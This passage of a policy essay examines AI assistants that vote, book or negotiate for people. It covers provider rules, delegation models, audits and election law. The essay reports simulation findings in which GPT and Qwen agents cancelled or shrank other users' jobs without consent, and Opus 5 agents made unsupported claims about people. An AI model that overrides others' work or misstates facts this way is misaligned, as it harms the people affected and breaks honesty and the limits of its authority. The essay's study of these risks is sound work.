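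GPT and Qwen agents cancelled or shrank other researchers' jobs without their consent about four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with this interference usually scored higher than other runs of the same scenario, so a higher total can come from conduct that many users would object to.

Different settings needed different fixes. A team lead that ranked jobs by value helped with the computing budget but made almost no difference to group orders. Blocking the order until the agent had read its messages worked better there. It fixed 73% of the Opus 5 runs that had failed, compared with 46% when the researchers just ran them again. At the clinic, the researchers told every agent to insist on a same-day visit for urgent patients, to use information from relatives, and to book before ending the call. The coordinator apparently didn't get these instructions and might also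 have improved with them.

The clinic result supports the division of work suggested above. Each patient kept a separate agent, and most of the benefit came from a shared rule about urgency, the kind of rule any clinic is entitled to set. However, these results come from simulations, and AI models helped write the scenarios.

### Why a city shouldn't have one coordinator

Paliskara and colleagues could score the computing budget because they had given every job a value and could calculate the best plan. Nobody can do this for the street designs. A coordinator would first have to decide how much one resident's parking space is worth compared with another's safer ride to school, and the vote is partly meant to settle that.

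Choosing the option with the highest total may also leave somebody with nothing. A researcher whose job doesn't run tonight can try again tomorrow, and may accept that other jobs matter more, but a voter is entitled to an equal say even if other people care more or have better plans.

A coordinating assistant would also run on a model with its own defaults, and anyone who influenced the assistant could change the whole result at once. Coordination is much easier to defend when people already agree on the aim. For example, one assistant could reasonably schedule 60 residents who want to speak at a public hearing, as long as it plays no part in deciding what they argue.

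### What the providers' own rules say

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its Claude models to behave, describes a model's decisions about how to respond as "more like policies than individual choices" and suggests imagining 1,000 different users who all send the same message. Its main example is a question about dangerous household chemicals, but the exercise also works for deciding what an assistant should do by default. If 1,000 residents ask Claude to handle the street vote and tell it nothing about their views, asking what they want is a better response to all 1,000 messages than voting for A.

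Anthropic also warns that errors can "be duplicated across conversations", and that nudging people towards Claude's own views could have an outsized effect because it talks to so many people. It wants Claude to avoid making people's views more alike. On political subjects, Claude should be even-handed and generally keep its opinions to itself unless someone asks. When Claude negotiates for one person against another copy of Claude, which may happen, Anthropic wants it to be honest and considerate towards the other side without representing that side's interests. This rule would prevent an assistant from exaggerating to get a clinic appointment, for example.

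OpenAI publishes similar principles in its Model Spec. *Our approach to the Model Spec* says the company intends to optimise answers for the user's benefit and not for revenue. According to Maginative's *7 Key Takeaways from OpenAI’s New Model Spec Update*, the rules also prohibit steering users by selectively emphasising or leaving out viewpoints. OpenAI's usage policies, as revised in October 2025, ban political campaigning and lobbying. One resident's letter about parking is presumably allowed, but the company would have to decide when thousands of similar letters become a campaign.

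Both companies' rules are less clear about when an assistant should ask the user a question. Anthropic wants Claude to ask when a request is truly ambiguous, but also considers it a fault to ask too many questions during simple tasks. OpenAI expects a model that carries out tasks to fill in missing details while limiting side effects. Filling in details is sensible when someone orders printer paper. A request to "send in my vote" can look just as simple, but if the user hasn't said how they want to vote, an assistant that fills in that detail makes the decision for them. A provider could close this gap by forbidding the assistant to choose a side on the user's behalf.

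Anthropic lets a business that builds a product on Claude turn off the default of balanced treatment of controversial subjects, for example for debate practice. The business can also keep its instructions to Claude confidential. Users can learn that confidential instructions exist, but not necessarily what they are. Anthropic forbids businesses to use Claude against their users' basic interests, but a slight political lean might not violate that rule.

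A published rule is also only a statement of intent. The preface to Askell and Carlsmith's *Claude's Constitution*, the online edition of the same document, says that Claude may not always live up to it. The Princeton study is encouraging, because ChatGPT hardly ever gave an outright recommendation. The Japanese experiment, in which rival companies' models favoured the same party, is less so. Anthropic asks for near-absolute honesty, yet Paliskara and colleagues found that Opus 5 agents made at least one unsupported claim about a person in 58% of their group orders and bookings. Those claims were not necessarily deliberate lies, and the judge was another copy of Opus 5, whose judgements were not checked against those of humans. None of these tests shows whether an assistant with a vote to cast and no instructions would ask, abstain or guess.

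### Asking first

Researchers have tried interviews, abstention and after-the-fact review with real users. Most of the other measures that providers could take are still only proposals.

The best evidence that an assistant should ask its users about an issue before acting for them comes from HABERMOLT, where agents that had interviewed their users on a topic wrote more varied opinions than agents that relied on memory. But users have to be willing to answer. *Generative AI as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* (Chen, Huang and Luo, 2025) uses game theory to work out how much people would tell an AI representative when explaining themselves takes effort.

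In their model, two people each have a preferred position on a line. A representative starts from a default position and moves towards its principal's as the principal reveals more:

position it argues for = λ × (principal's position) + (1 − λ) × default

Here λ is 0 if the principal reveals nothing and 1 if they reveal everything. The group's decision is the average of the two representatives' positions. Each person wants the decision to be close to their own position, but finds each further bit of explanation more burdensome than the last.

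Suppose the default is 0 and both people want 3. With the cost formula that Chen and colleagues use in their simulations, each person reports a preference only two thirds of the way from the default to what they want, because each benefits from what the other says. The decision is 2. If one wants 3 and the other wants −3, they compete and each goes eight ninths of the way, and the decision is 0, halfway between what they want. So the default does more harm to people who share an unusual view than to people who disagree.

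The problem gets worse in larger groups, where each person has less influence on the average. If the same formula applied to 18 or more people who all wanted 3, none of them would think it worthwhile to explain anything, and the decision would be the default. Real people also explain themselves for other reasons, just as they vote when one vote hardly matters. Still, a provider can't count on users to correct a default, so it should make the questions that matter quick to answer.

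Chen and colleagues model people who say too little but don't model people who lie, and the averaging rule would also reward exaggeration. If one person wants 3 and the other's representative argues for 0, the first can get 3 by claiming to want 6. A vote between two options removes this incentive, because a resident who overstates their support for option A still has only one vote.

### Abstaining when the assistant knows too little

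HABERMOLT's agents already abstain from debates when they judge that they know too little about their user. The opinions they wrote from memory were still very similar, which suggests that this test isn't strict enough. Requiring a minimum profile length wouldn't be much better, because longer profiles didn't make the opinions more distinctive.

Before voting on someone's behalf, an assistant could take a short test. It would predict the person's answers to ten yes-or-no questions, the person would answer them, and the assistant could vote only if it got at least eight right. An assistant that guessed at random would pass about 5% of the time. One that was right 62% of the time, like the average agent in the Stanford class, would pass about 20% of the time, and one that was right 85% of the time would pass 82% of the time. The questions would have to concern the issue at hand, since predicting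 someone's views on company pay is little evidence that an assistant can predict their views on cycle lanes. For a single vote, it would be simpler to ask the person which design they want. The test makes more sense for someone who wants an assistant to handle fifty votes a year.

Nobody appears to have tested such a threshold in a real vote. Abstention can also bias a result if the people the assistant knows little about differ from everyone else, but at least it doesn't invent votes for them.

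### Review afterwards or approval beforehand

Users' review afterwards has had little effect in HABERMOLT. Low and colleagues report that only 8 of 91 users ever revised an opinion, despite weekly emails, and that 82% of opinions were never changed. Apparently nobody changed a ranking, although the rankings decide which statement wins.

The opinions were so alike that it is hard to assume the other 83 users were happy with their agents. Users who said nothing may have been satisfied, or they may not have opened the email. A provider could find out by asking a random sample of users for their views before showing them what the agent wrote.

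Review also becomes less useful as an agent does more. A correction doesn't carry over to earlier debates, so a user whose agent has made the same mistake in 50 debates would have to find and correct each one. The platform also can't distinguish correcting a mistake from changing one's mind. Low and colleagues suggest asking users which it was, prompting them while they are already on the site, and keeping an agent's memory in separate pieces so that a correction to one piece can reach everything that depended on it.

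If the assistant must get approval before voting, it does nothing when the user doesn't respond, rather than treating silence as consent. This would prevent most unwanted votes, but many people might never respond and so lose the benefit of delegation. The number would depend on how much effort a response takes, and pressing "approve" takes less effort than revising an opinion.

The order of the questions matters too. If the assistant shows someone a finished letter in favour of A and asks for approval, the person is more likely to go along with A. If it first asks "Which design do you prefer, or do you have no view?", the person has to make the choice, and the assistant can then write the letter. It seems reasonable to require the assistant to ask first for each public comment and each contested vote, and to let people give general permission for routine matters such as approving the minutes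 of a meeting.

### More than one model

Free Systems recommends that AI companies offer a range of models with different political outlooks instead of one supposedly neutral model for everybody. People could then choose a named outlook, as they now choose a newspaper or a party. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) commits the company to letting people customise its models, though this is not the same as offering a choice of political outlooks.

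A range of outlooks among AI models would help most with questions of value. It would help less with factual mistakes, since Kim and colleagues found that the more accurate models tend to make the same errors even when they come from different companies. It would also help little if one model were the default and most people kept it, as most Australian voters kept their party's ranking of the candidates.

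### Warnings about wording and updates

Free Systems also proposes warning users when an assistant's advice depends on a proposal's wording. The assistant could run the rewriting test described earlier on each proposal and tell the user if the advice changed. Hall showed that wording can reverse a recommendation, but not that warnings would help people resist its influence.

A provider could give a similar warning before an update. Suppose it runs the old version of the model twice on the same 400,000 requests, and 8,000 votes differ through ordinary randomness, about half in each direction. If the new version then changes 20,000 votes, nearly all from B to A, the update almost certainly caused the shift. The provider could fix the model, or contact those 20,000 people and hold their votes until they reply.

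Publishing changes to the rules is not enough, because a new model can behave differently under the same rules. Maginative reports that OpenAI planned to post all updates to its Model Spec on a dedicated website, which would let outsiders follow what the company intends. But when Google updated Gemini 2.5 Flash, a different toilet paper became the best seller in the mock shop, and no one could have predicted that from published principles.

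### Published totals and outside audits

A provider could also publish how delegated choices fell in total, and separate the people who gave instructions from the people who didn't. In the original version of the city, it would publish this:

| | Votes for A | Votes for B |
|---|---|---|
| People who gave instructions | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| People who gave none | 200,000 | 0 |
| Total | 300,000 | 100,000 |

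The middle row clearly shows that the default decided the result. Without it, the last row could be mistaken for real agreement. The provider should publish the figures only after voting has closed, so that they don't influence people who haven't voted, and should leave out groups so small that the figures would reveal someone's vote.

These figures depend on what the provider counts as an instruction. A company that wanted to look careful could count a user's two-year-old remark about traffic as one. Outside auditors could check by reading a random sample of records, with the users' permission, and asking those users what they had wanted. They would also need to see any confidential instructions from businesses, since ordinary users can't. Repeating the same questions every week for invented principals, as suggested earlier, needs no cooperation from the provider, but it can't show how the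 assistant treats real people with long histories.

Published totals would give providers some reason to ask better questions, because a large number in the middle row would be embarrassing. They would also reveal how much influence a provider has, which it may prefer not to disclose. Providers are therefore unlikely to publish them unless a customer or a law requires it.

### Duties of loyalty

In common-law countries, human agents have a legal duty to be loyal to the people they act for, to stay within the authority those people have given them, and to avoid serving anyone with opposing interests unless everyone concerned agrees. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of American law, treats a computer program as a tool and not as an agent in this sense, so any duty would fall on the company or person behind it.

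The legal scholar Jack Balkin argued in 2016 that companies that collect people's data and invite their trust should be *information fiduciaries*, with duties like those of doctors and lawyers. In 2020 Anthony Aguirre and colleagues made a similar case for loyalty in AI systems, and Hall wants something close to a fiduciary duty for AI delegates. Lina Khan and David Pozen objected to Balkin's proposal in 2019 because a company's directors already owe duties to its shareholders, who may profit from practices that harm its users.

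The providers' current rules fall short of the fiduciary duty a lawyer owes a client, who would expect to come first. Anthropic generally gives the most trust to itself, then to the businesses that build on Claude, and then to users. It says this order is not strict, and it guarantees users some protections that businesses can't remove.

A duty of loyalty would forbid a provider from selling its users' votes to a parking company. It wouldn't necessarily stop the assistant from casting the same default vote for many users, because it could be acting loyally towards each of them if it guessed that option A was most likely to suit that person. A duty to stay within the authority users have given it would help more, because an assistant authorised to vote only for what a resident wants has no authority to vote when it doesn't know what she wants.

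The rules on conflicts of interest would need adapting. Lawyers in one firm generally can't represent both sides of a lawsuit, even if they never discuss it. Applied to copies of a model, that rule would stop one company from serving supporters of both A and B, so people would have to choose their assistant by how they planned to vote. An election doesn't need such a rule, because recording both sides' votes correctly harms nobody. The rule makes more sense when two copies bargain against each other over the price of a house.

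Enforcement would be difficult too. The wrong vote deprives one resident of about a 1 in 75,000 chance of changing the result, so hardly anyone would sue. A regulator would have to act for all 200,000 residents at once, or someone would have to bring a group action for them.

### What election law requires

Recent election law mostly concerns what AI systems show people. Brazil goes furthest by banning chatbots from recommending or ranking candidates, though reporters found that several still did so. More than half of American states have laws against deceptive AI-generated images, sound or video in campaigns. Since October 2025, the European Union has required political advertisements to carry labels naming who paid for them. That rule would probably apply if a party paid a provider for favourable treatment, but if an assistant's default behaviour favoured a party by accident, there would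 be no sponsor to name.

The EU's AI Act comes closer to addressing delegation. It classes AI systems intended to influence how people vote in elections or referendums as high-risk, which brings duties to manage risks, keep records and allow for human oversight. Because the category depends on what the provider intends the system to do, an app designed to recommend votes might well qualify, while a general assistant that also answers questions about parties may not. These duties were originally due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until December 2027 at the latest.

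American federal law on who may help people vote could be a useful model. Voters who need help because of a disability, or because they can't read or write, may choose almost anyone except their employer or an officer or agent of their union. The rule excludes people with a particular kind of power over the voter, whether or not they would abuse it. A similar rule could stop employers from supplying the assistant that their staff use to vote.

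All of these laws are about public elections, so they would do little about an assistant that votes by default at a company meeting or in a residents' association, where people are likely to delegate votes to AI first.
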